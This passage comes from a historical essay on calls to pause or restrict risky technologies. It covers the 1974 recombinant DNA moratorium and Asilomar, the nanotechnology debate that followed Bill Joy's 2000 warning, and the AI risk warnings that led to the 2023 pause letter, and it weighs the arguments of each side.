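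Biologists who heard Boyer's results at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and it put Berg in charge of a committee. The committee published a letter in *Science* on July 26, 1974, titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other cells. For experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, the committee asked only for careful thought.

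The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would sacrifice some worthwhile research. They wanted the delay to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. Boyer and Cohen signed, although the letter restricted their own work. So did James Watson, who had worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick. Many scientists disliked the request, but Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everybody observed it. The nearest precedent cited in Time's *Doomsday* was from 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

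### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar in February 1975, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists who had promised not to file stories until the meeting ended. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. They wanted an agreement on laboratory safety and did not expect one on broader issues.

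For most of the three days, agreement looked unlikely. Specialists in viruses, plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) and animal cells each suspected that the others would restrict their work. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, frightened the audience by explaining what might happen to scientists and their institutions if an experiment injured somebody. The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement, and in the morning the participants approved it with four or five votes against, including those of Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

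The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed that most of the work should resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment.

| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
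| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Some work with disease-causing bacteria | Airlocks, showers, filtered or burned exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
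| Too dangerous for now | Copying genes for toxins, or DNA from highly dangerous germs | Scientists should not do the experiment |

Some of these precautions were overdue. Biologists had been sucking cultures into glass tubes by mouth, protected only by a cotton plug, and many newcomers to the field had little training in handling germs.

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, championed breeding strains that could not survive outside the laboratory. Suppose physical barriers let out one bacterium in a million and only one in a million of those could live in the wild. Together the two barriers would reduce the risk to one in a trillion, provided they failed independently. The organisers expected gains of "many orders of magnitude", but Grace reports that the weakened *E. coli* was hardier than its designers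 had believed.

The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories that received federal money. The agency issued its full guidelines on June 23, 1976.

### Cambridge and Congress

On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a new containment laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci had suggested to reporters that the scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. The hearing lasted until one in the morning. Two weeks later the council voted for its own three-month moratorium and set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist.

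The board's members visited laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. They then recommended rules much like the NIH's existing ones, and the council made those rules a city ordinance. Cambridge was the first American city to pass a law on recombinant DNA.

In Congress, Representative Richard Ottinger proposed to enforce the guidelines with prison terms and fines of up to $50,000. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Members had introduced 16 bills by 1978, but none became law. Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill after scientists lobbied against it. The journalist Victor McElheny, who covered Asilomar for the New York Times, says in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* that another cause was mutual dislike between the chairs of the House committee and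 subcommittee handling the legislation. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in 1977.

The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. By then some organisers of Asilomar wanted to abolish the advisory committee they had asked for.

### Watson's reversal

Watson had once been cautious. At the 1973 meeting a Yale scientist said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for the sake of progress against cancer. Watson replied that he could not take them so lightly, since the people who died might have nothing to do with the research. He signed the Berg letter the next year. But at Asilomar he called for an end to the moratorium, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

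He soon made the charge of alarmism as harshly as anyone. He called himself a "jackass" for having signed and the moratorium "a silly emotional response". By 1977 he was calling critics of the research "kooks" and "incompetents", Time reported. The next year he gave a paper the title *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly*. He compared the whole affair to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s, for a nuclear war that never came. The comparison was poor, because the absence of a war hardly shows that there had been no danger of one.

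Bernard Davis, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, also insulted the critics, calling them "hysterics" or people out to wreck a field. Unlike Watson, who mostly attacked the people giving the warning, Davis also disputed the warning itself. He argued that doctors had long handled very contagious germs safely, and that the critics did not understand how hard it is for a microbe to become capable of causing disease. He offered to drink recombinant DNA in public.

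Watson and Lederberg's more serious argument was that nobody could measure the risks, so nobody could say how strict a rule ought to be or when it would be safe to lift it. They thought rules made without this knowledge would bring the police into the laboratory, and Lederberg told the conference that its proposals were in danger of "crystallizing into legislation".

They were partly right. The Cambridge ordinance was a law, and Congress threatened to pass another for about two years. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the 1976 guidelines had no clear revision process. Proposals to loosen them could therefore look like attempts to break them. By early 1979 Singer herself was complaining that the committee was relaxing the guidelines too slowly.

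Silence might not have served the scientists any better. Berg argued that they won the public's trust because they raised the danger themselves, before a reporter or a disaffected colleague could raise it against them. But even Berg was unsure in 1977, when a television interviewer asked whether he regretted speaking out. He said it had been right at the time, but he didn't know what he would do if he faced the choice again.

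### Critics on the other side

Other scientists thought that the biologists were being too lenient with themselves. Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at Caltech and had attended Asilomar, feared not only laboratory accidents but also the consequences of breaching what he called an "evolutionary barrier" between species. An organism that escapes can multiply, and nobody can recall it. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, supported efforts to ban the research there and at MIT. He also disputed the benefits, arguing that society could fight cancer better by removing carcinogens from the environment.

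Biologists later found that DNA moves between species in nature, which weakened Sinsheimer's argument about the barrier and meant that recombinant DNA experiments were less of a departure than they had seemed. Neither Sinsheimer nor his critics could have known this in 1975.

The complaint about self-interest has held up better, because it would have been fair whether or not the technique was dangerous. The activist group Science for the People told the Asilomar conference in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. Grace collects evidence that supports this claim. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have rationalised away his concerns if the experiment had been his.

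At the conference, the panel on animal viruses first proposed to resume most work under existing rules for tumour viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented, saying such experiments should wait for safer carriers of the DNA. A day later the panel unanimously endorsed using both physical barriers and weakened organisms.

The Cambridge board is a rough check on how far self-interest had distorted the rules. Its members had no careers in the field to protect and heard Wald debate the Asilomar organiser David Baltimore, yet they settled on rules close to the NIH guidelines. This suggests the scientists' rules were not especially lenient, though the board started from a draft that the scientists had largely shaped.

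### Whether the work would go elsewhere

The race argument had little effect on the moratorium. Laboratories competed hard, mostly for discoveries, but rivals in other countries received the same request at the same time. Scientists from Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union came to Asilomar. A British government working party had already reported on the problem, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a European advisory committee that worked on guidelines from 1975 to 1980. Walters finds that the industrial countries later loosened their rules at roughly the same pace, so a scientist had less to gain by moving abroad.

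A few people did move. Thomas Maniatis left his Harvard laboratory for Cold Spring Harbor on Long Island because it had tighter containment, not to escape the safety rules. Biogen, founded in 1978, put its first major laboratory in Geneva. McElheny connects such moves with the fear that a patchwork of American laws would cripple the industry.

The argument carried more weight against those laws. According to McElheny, politicians came to accept that biotechnology was an important new industry that Japan or another country might seize. Berg told Grace that the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in a ban. But by then the feared accidents weren't happening, which was another good reason to lose interest, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

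Grace finds that companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and more rigorously than most universities did. Many people had expected companies to be the weak point, because the guidelines bound only those who took government money. But companies had more money to spend on safety and strong incentives to comply.

The Soviet Union is a more troubling case because, while its scientists were attending Asilomar, its government was starting a secret programme to use the new genetics in biological weapons, including antibiotic-resistant germs. So the claim that everybody observed the moratorium holds for open science but perhaps not for secret research. Still, it is hard to see how delaying university research by seven months left anyone less safe from Soviet weapons.

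### Was the pause a mistake?

Berg wrote that by 2004 scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments, with no documented harm to public health. Precautions can't explain most of that record, because scientists did the great majority of the experiments after the rules had loosened. The warning was a false alarm in the sense that the accidents the Berg committee feared would mostly not have happened even without precautions.

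But the record since 1975 cannot show that the pause was irrational, because nobody had that record in 1974. Mertz said that she did not want to create "a monster that killed a million people". If she had put the chance of that at one in a thousand, and thought that a pause and some rules would halve it, the precautions would have saved 500 lives on average. The drawback was a delay to a technique that had no practical use yet. So a person who thought the danger very unlikely could still reasonably sign the letter.

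The delay may also have harmed some patients. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH's rules together set the research back by two or three years at most. Until 1985, doctors treated children with growth hormone from the glands of corpses, and some of it carried a fatal brain disease. If hormone made by bacteria had been available a couple of years sooner, a few of those children might have avoided the disease.

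Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. The polio vaccine record was available in 1973. At Asilomar, two British researchers presented evidence that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb such calculations, and it took another meeting, in 1977, before experts dismissed the danger that the strain would become a serious germ. So the seven-month moratorium is easier to defend than the strict rules that lasted until the end of 1978.

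It is unclear whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace points out that if organisms escaped once a month, better procedures that halved the chance of an outbreak would be a fair success against a germ that caused stomach aches, but would delay disaster by only about a month if the germ could destroy civilisation.

### Why the moratorium held

The field was small enough that a few leading scientists could draw up an invitation list covering most of the important laboratories. Several of those who called for the pause had among the most to lose from it. The scientists calling for it kept the list of forbidden experiments short, partly so that others would accept it, and everyone knew that a conference would reconsider the matter within months.

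Biologists also had almost nothing to gain by cheating in secret. A biologist gets credit for a discovery only by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach, so no inspectors were needed. In the two-player game, by contrast, a rival who races in secret can take the lead. Companies and armies also differ from biologists, because they can benefit from results they keep to themselves.

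Once the guidelines replaced the moratorium, the threat of losing funding helped to enforce them. Most of the money came from the NIH and the National Science Foundation, so a scientist who broke the rules could lose grants for the rest of their career. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without permission to treat two patients with recombinant DNA. The NIH penalised him even though he had done it in Israel and Italy. Scientists also feared lawsuits, and they knew that Congress might write the rules if they failed to.

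Finally, experiments could settle much of the dispute. In one test, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which proved a very poor way to infect them. The guidelines slowed such tests, because studying a possible hazard meant creating it first. But researchers could create it on a small scale inside a sealed laboratory, then loosen the rules when the results were good.

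Grace asked whether this was a fair precedent for work on AI risk. She found that the biologists, too, faced a new kind of danger that was hard to reason about and too serious to learn about by trial and error. She saw two main differences. More of the leading scientists were worried in biology than in AI, and they were worried about experiments already under way, whereas most work on AI risk in 2015 concerned dangers at least 15 years away. Both differences have since shrunk, now that the head of a leading AI company warns of dangers within months.

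Commercial pressure is a larger difference today. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's would be harder to reach now, because fields are bigger and competition is fiercer. Commercial pressure was already growing in biology before the controversy ended. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976, and its share price doubled immediately when it went public in October 1980.

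## Bill Joy's warning and the nanotechnology debate, 2000 to 2003

In the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, the computer scientist Bill Joy asked the world to give up some technologies for good, before anybody had built them. He was asking for far more than the biologists of 1974, who had sought a few months' delay to a few kinds of experiment. Joy had written much of Berkeley Unix, an influential operating system, and was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In the *New York Times*, Markoff (2000) called him "an unlikely prophet", because people in his industry were usually optimistic and pleased with themselves.

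Joy's essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", warned about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nanotechnology means building things at the scale of atoms and molecules, and Joy used "robotics" to mean machines that would eventually be more intelligent than people. He traced his alarm to a conversation in 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected humans to merge with such machines. They spoke at a conference run by the technology writer George Gilder, who later co-wrote one of the most scornful replies to the essay.

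### Why self-replication mattered

Joy thought these technologies more dangerous than nuclear weapons, partly because an engineered germ or a tiny robot could copy itself and keep spreading, whereas a bomb explodes only once. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined a molecular machine that takes a thousand seconds to copy itself. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would have become more than 68 billion, provided they didn't run out of materials or energy. The extreme case, in which such machines consume everything alive, became known as "grey goo".

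Joy also worried that a small group or even one person could use the new technologies to cause mass destruction. He expected them to need only knowledge and ordinary equipment, whereas a nuclear bomb takes plutonium or enriched uranium, and usually large plants that other countries can spot.

An invented example shows why it matters how many people have access to a dangerous technology. Suppose ten governments can each start a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about one in 100,000. If a million people have the same ability and are each as unlikely to use it, the chance rises to 63%. Deterrence is little help against so many people, some of whom may not care whether they survive.

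Joy needed both claims for his full argument. If only a few governments could build replicators, those governments could treat them much like other weapons. If anyone could make a weapon but it didn't spread, it would do limited damage.

### What relinquishment would require

Joy called his remedy relinquishment, meaning holding back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He admitted that this would be hard, and nearly everyone would have to agree. Inspectors would have to check compliance as they do under weapons treaties, but in private companies and ordinary laboratories as well as military ones, and companies would have to give up some of their secrecy. Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to swear something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

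The biologists' moratorium had worked without inspectors, but a company might profit from a forbidden machine without publishing anything. Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to renounce biological weapons on its own in 1969, before an international treaty banned them. He thought the Americans had seen that such weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so inventing them would mostly help terrorists and hostile states. This is a good answer to the race argument when the main obstacle to building a weapon is not knowing how, because the country that builds it first removes much of that obstacle for everyone else.

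### Kurzweil's narrower ban

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the danger. He had helped alert Joy to it, and he often defended Joy's forecasts against sceptics. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that giving up whole fields was neither possible nor desirable. He called nanotechnology "simply the inevitable result of a persistent trend toward miniaturization", which thousands of people were advancing for their own reasons in unconnected projects. He thought a ban would therefore drive the work underground, where terrorists might end up with a monopoly on the expertise. It would also delay treatments for cancer and other diseases. He also thought that any country or company that gave up such technologies would be committing economic suicide.

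Kurzweil wanted only what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could replicate in a natural environment. Another was the broadcast architecture, a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which a machine has to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central computer, so it stops copying if the computer stops sending them.

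These are real answers to Joy, and the point about cures is especially strong because people were already sick, while self-replicating machines were still hypothetical. The claim of inevitability is weaker, because a trend towards smaller parts does not by itself produce a machine that copies itself. Chip makers have shrunk transistors for decades without making one that can build another. Kurzweil's own proposals depend on this distinction, since he would let miniaturisation continue but not allow self-replication in the wild. He wrote that if he and Joy disagreed at all, it was about how finely to draw the line.

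Kurzweil took some comfort from how well defences against computer viruses had worked. People had feared that viruses would ruin computer networks, but defences had kept the damage to well under a tenth of 1% of the benefit of computers. He granted that computer viruses don't kill people, and argued that society would respond far more intensely to a replicator that did. It probably would, but the victim of a computer virus can restore files from a backup and install a patch, whereas even a strong response to a deadly replicator would come too late if the first outbreak were catastrophic.

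### Disarming the responsible

The philosopher Max More made a more combative case in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He doubted that six billion people would all renounce technologies that promised wealth, medicine and weapons. He noted that governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, although those are frightening and fairly easy to detect. He argued that a ban obeyed only by responsible people would leave the technology to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition", so open societies should speed up and develop defences. He thought this applied even to Kurzweil's narrower ban, because the least careful developers would ignore that too.

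More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and may win eternal happiness. He accused both men of rigging the comparison. To see when his objection succeeds, suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban that held worldwide would cut the risk of extinction by 30 percentage points, while a ban that only responsible people obeyed would raise it by 5 points. If q is the chance that the ban would hold worldwide, it is worth attempting when 30q is greater than 5(1 − q), or when q is above 1/7 (about 14%). If the chance is "practically zero", as More claimed, even a huge danger does not justify the attempt. Counting the lost cures would raise the threshold. But a government could avoid most of the loss by restraining itself only if everybody else did, much as two of the atomic energy commissioners had proposed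 in 1949.

The history of biological weapons partly supports both men. The secret Soviet programme, which broke the treaty, is what More would have predicted. But the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, much as Oppenheimer's committee had said it could retaliate without the hydrogen bomb. The threat of nuclear retaliation is less useful against terrorists, whom it may not deter.

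Joy and More also disagreed about values. More called ageing and death a "serial extinction" of humanity and held that survival alone was not enough. He wrote that relinquishment would not necessarily be the most ethical choice, even if it improved the odds of survival. Few people who worry about extinction would accept that view, but More was unusually frank about it.

The rest of his article is harder on Joy than on Joy's argument. More accused him of "unbalanced fear-mongering", called relinquishment a fantasy worthy of the most blinkered hippies of the 1960s, and complained that Joy had scared the public without reading those who had studied the subject for years. The complaint about reading was partly fair, because the Foresight Institute had been working on safeguards against runaway replicators, and Joy's readers would have benefited from hearing more about them.

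### What Joy left out

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had overlooked how society shapes technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they recalled that enthusiasts in the 1950s expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. Neither happened, because protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours greatly slowed the technology. Genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable in 1999, but a year later consumers were boycotting them and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds.

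Brown and Duguid also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning they assumed that the later steps are trivial once somebody has taken the first. Merkle and Drexler had run computer simulations of molecular machines at Xerox's research centre, and Brown and Duguid accepted that these showed such devices were possible in theory. But nobody had a detailed plan for getting from a simulation to a working device.

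This reply exposes an assumption in Joy's essay that nothing would interfere between the invention and the disaster. It also answers technological determinism, and so applies to Kurzweil's claim of inevitability as much as to Joy's fears. But the controls in its examples worked on large companies that need customers and permits. A boycott that can stop Monsanto from selling a seed can't stop a small group that wants to release a plague. Some of the opposition to nuclear power also came from people living near Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, after the accidents there. Joy warned that people might not get a chance to learn from an accident with replicators.

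Brown and Duguid compared Joy to earlier prophets whose warnings, they argued, had helped to prevent the futures they described. Their examples were Thomas Malthus, who predicted starvation, and H.G. Wells, who predicted that technology would crush society. Malthus is a doubtful example, because farmers had plenty of other reasons to grow more food. Brown and Duguid's title is ruder than their conclusion, where they thanked Joy for saying that there could be trouble ahead.

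### The labels

Other critics hardly engaged with replication or access. Joy had quoted a passage about machines taking control from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose mail bombs killed three people. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) said that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on this one extract from an essay about something else. According to Singularity Weblog's *Bill Joy At TED*, there was a great outcry that Joy was a Luddite with ideological links to Kaczynski. The same charge would have applied to Kurzweil, who quoted Kaczynski in his reply to Joy and agreed with Kaczynski that the benefits and risks of technology are deeply entangled.

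Gilder and Richard Vigilante replied in 2001 with "Stop Everything... It's Techno-Horror!" in *The American Spectator*, which mocked Joy and attacked his motive for raising the alarm. Attacking his motive was a weak reply, since his whole argument was in print for them to answer. If anything, he was speaking against his own interests, because Sun sold powerful computers and he wrote that he could imagine someday feeling obliged to stop his own work on software.

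Sid Karin, who directed a national partnership of supercomputing centres, disagreed with most of Joy's analysis without labelling him. He asked why Joy had singled out three technologies when computing already raised serious privacy problems, and he thought fear might be keeping people from making good use of nuclear power. But he said Joy was right to raise his concerns, and urged other engineers to join in.

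### Drexler and Smalley

By 2003 the argument had moved to whether Drexler's "assemblers" were possible. He described them as devices that would build almost anything by putting reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought assemblers could not work. He was also a leading advocate of federal funding for nanotechnology and believed talk of its dangers threatened public support.

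On December 1, 2003, Chemical & Engineering News printed four letters between Drexler and Smalley as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Smalley had argued in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. He had also objected that they would be too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler opened the exchange by calling this a straw man. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside living cells, do precise chemistry without such fingers, and he said his assemblers wouldn't need them either.

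Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and so cannot make steel, silicon or anything else that is unstable in water. If Drexler's machines were like enzymes, he argued, they could build little beyond "the meat and bone of biology". If they worked without water, Drexler would have to describe a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries.

Drexler answered that he was proposing small factories with computers, conveyors and positioning arms. A mechanical arm would bring two molecules together at the right angle and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping all other molecules away. Smalley said that pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction. A chemist has to guide many atoms at once, he said, so the arm would need something like an enzyme on its tip, which brings back the problem of water. He suspected that an arm could reliably perform very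 few reactions.

After disputing the warning on its merits, Smalley turned to children's fear of nanobots, which was not evidence about the chemistry. He described a talk he had given to about 700 school students near Houston. He had read 30 of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he promised that there would be no such monster.

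Drexler both warned about nanotechnology and argued for racing to develop it. He had written since the 1980s that replicating assemblers could threaten life on Earth. He now told Smalley that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies "imperative", and that in a competitive world failing to develop the technology would amount to "unilateral disarmament". He also said that his proposed factories could build more factories but would contain no swarms of roaming nanobots. That makes an accidental spread of replicating machines less likely, but it does little to address fears about what an enemy might manufacture.

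### The nanotechnology act

President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) two days after the letters appeared. It authorised about $3.7 billion for research at five federal agencies over fiscal years 2005 to 2008, though Congress still had to appropriate the money. The National Science Foundation was to get about $1.7 billion, the Department of Energy about $1.5 billion, and the Environmental Protection Agency less than 1% of the total.

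Lawmakers had heard the race argument from several people. *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) reports that witnesses told Congress that Japan, Europe, Russia, Korea and China were all serious competitors. Christine Peterson, the president of Drexler's own institute, warned that falling behind would be "militarily disastrous". Government spending on nanotechnology around the world grew sevenfold between 1997 and 2003. But Mihail Roco, who coordinated the American effort, said that other countries had copied the national programme the United States set up in 2000, so the competition was partly a response to American policy.

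Congress also took Joy's subject seriously, at least in the text of the act. One goal of the programme was to ensure "United States global leadership", but the act also required officials to consider ethical and environmental concerns during the research, including the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It called for citizens' panels and a centre to study the effects on society. It also ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether the country needed standards or guidelines for self-replicating machines and their release into nature.

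Fisher and Mahajan could not tell whether the clause about artificial intelligence was a sensible precaution or an empty concession meant to lull worried people. Congress's commitment seems to have had limits, since a House committee rejected an amendment that would have reserved at least 5% of the funds (roughly $184 million) for research on social and ethical effects.

An earlier version of the bill had also ordered a study of whether Drexler's molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final version asked instead about "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into structures without a mechanical arm to place them. The New Atlantis (2004) pointed out that chemists had already achieved this. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, the industry's lobby, admitted that it had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed. The lobby's president,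 Mark Modzelewski, nevertheless mocked the people who complained as "denizens of their mom's basements" who had an elaborate fantasy about a cabal. The companies wanted federal money for better materials and coatings, and Drexler's vision, which included frightening scenarios, was bad publicity. But if they were sure he was wrong, an independent study would have been the simplest way to show it.

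In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a National Research Council committee found that Drexler's calculations used accepted science but that experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket. The committee concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of the factories Drexler proposed "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". This supported neither Smalley's certainty that they were impossible nor Drexler's confidence that they would work. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the ideas.

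### How the forecasts fared

Nobody has built a self-replicating nanomachine of the kind Joy and Drexler described. Kurzweil estimated in 2000 that such machines were probably more than two decades away, so it is still a little too early to say the warning was wrong. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, optimistically predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, clean up the environment and extend human life. As of late 2026, those tools do not exist either.

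The most likely explanation for this is that the machines are extremely hard to build. Relinquishment doesn't explain it, since governments were spending heavily on nanotechnology. But the people who dismissed the danger may have helped to prevent it. Smalley and the industry lobby pushed molecular manufacturing to the margins of a field that was spending billions, so few researchers had the money to try it. If the machines were possible, the result was a kind of fine-grained relinquishment that nobody had to negotiate.

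Genetics moved much faster. Joy and Kurzweil had both warned that small laboratories would soon be able to make dangerous germs. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. No attacker is known to have used a germ made this way, and the same science has produced treatments, including gene editing for sickle cell disease, that a broad ban might have prevented. This record partly supports both sides, and the danger Joy described remains.

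The sceptics were most wrong about robotics. Brown and Duguid wrote in 2000 that computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the learning abilities, language or common sense of a five-year-old. That described the machines of the time reasonably well, but it was a poor guide to the next 25 years. AI models now converse fluently, write software and help to build their own successors. Joy had expected machines as intelligent as people by about 2030, a forecast that many readers found far-fetched at the time but that no longer seems so.

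Joy kept warning about biology. In October 2005, in *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the American government's decision to publish the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed about 50 million people, "extremely foolish". They argued that making the virus from its genome would be easier than building an atomic bomb from its design, because it takes no plutonium or enriched uranium, and that the virus could kill far more people. They wanted scientists to publish the useful findings, such as which mutations made the virus so deadly, but to share the full sequence only under security controls. They also called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. Five years earlier the two had disagreed over how much knowledge to give up, but they agreed on restricting this genome, which was already public by then.

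In a TED talk some years after his essay, Joy described technologies that excited him and others that worried him. In Singularity Weblog's summary, his message was that we can't pick the future but we can steer it. He later invested in clean energy. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Laude × CSGE*, a notice of a more recent talk by Joy on fifty years of computing and the future of AI, lists him as an investor in Nodra.AI and an unpaid adviser to the company.

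## The AI warnings of 2023 and the replies to them

Warnings about intelligent machines returned to the news in 2014 and 2015, this time from people far better known than Joy. The physicist Stephen Hawking said full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because machines could redesign themselves much faster than people evolve. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, compared AI research to "summoning the demon". He gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, then a new non-profit working on large risks from technology.

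### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply. He said in February 2015, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he saw no "realistic path" from the systems he was building to the ones people feared. He said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. A forum post, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, quotes him explaining that Mars might be dangerously crowded in a few hundred years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He guessed that machines might take hundreds or even thousands of years to match people. He repeated the comparison a year later in Higginbotham (2016), *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, while predicting that robots would put people out of work.

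Ng argued that safety work can come too early, because nobody yet knows what the dangerous machines will look like. That is sensible if the danger is centuries away, but Ng admitted that he didn't know how far away it was. He also compared worrying about the danger to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but nobody was moving people to Mars in 2015, whereas his own employer was paying him to make machines more intelligent.

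In *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, Sherman (2015) collected the views of five other experts who were just as confident. The economist David Autor thought that work requiring common sense and creativity remained immensely hard to automate. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of a machine intelligence company, said there was no existential threat for the coming decades and that "we can easily change direction" if one appeared. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft fundamentally did not believe that people would lose control of AI.

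These forecasts looked wrong by late 2026, when AI agents were writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and working for long periods without supervision. Ng still describes extinction as science fiction, but *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, a 2025 letter on his teaching company's website, is about whether China will overtake the United States. Horvitz signed the 2023 extinction statement. That doesn't quite contradict what he said in 2015, since a person can think a disaster unlikely and still want governments to guard against it.

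The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, nominated "alarmists" such as Musk and Hawking in December 2015 for its annual Luddite Award, which names the year's worst "innovation killers" (ITIF, 2015). Musk had helped to found OpenAI ten days earlier. The "alarmists" won with 27% of a public vote, according to The Independent's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking win 'Luddite of the Year' award*. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither man was really a Luddite. When it announced the result, the foundation explained that it worried panic would discourage investment in AI (ITIF, 2016). Spending on AI has since grown enormously.

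### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available, in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety rules to ensure that new systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

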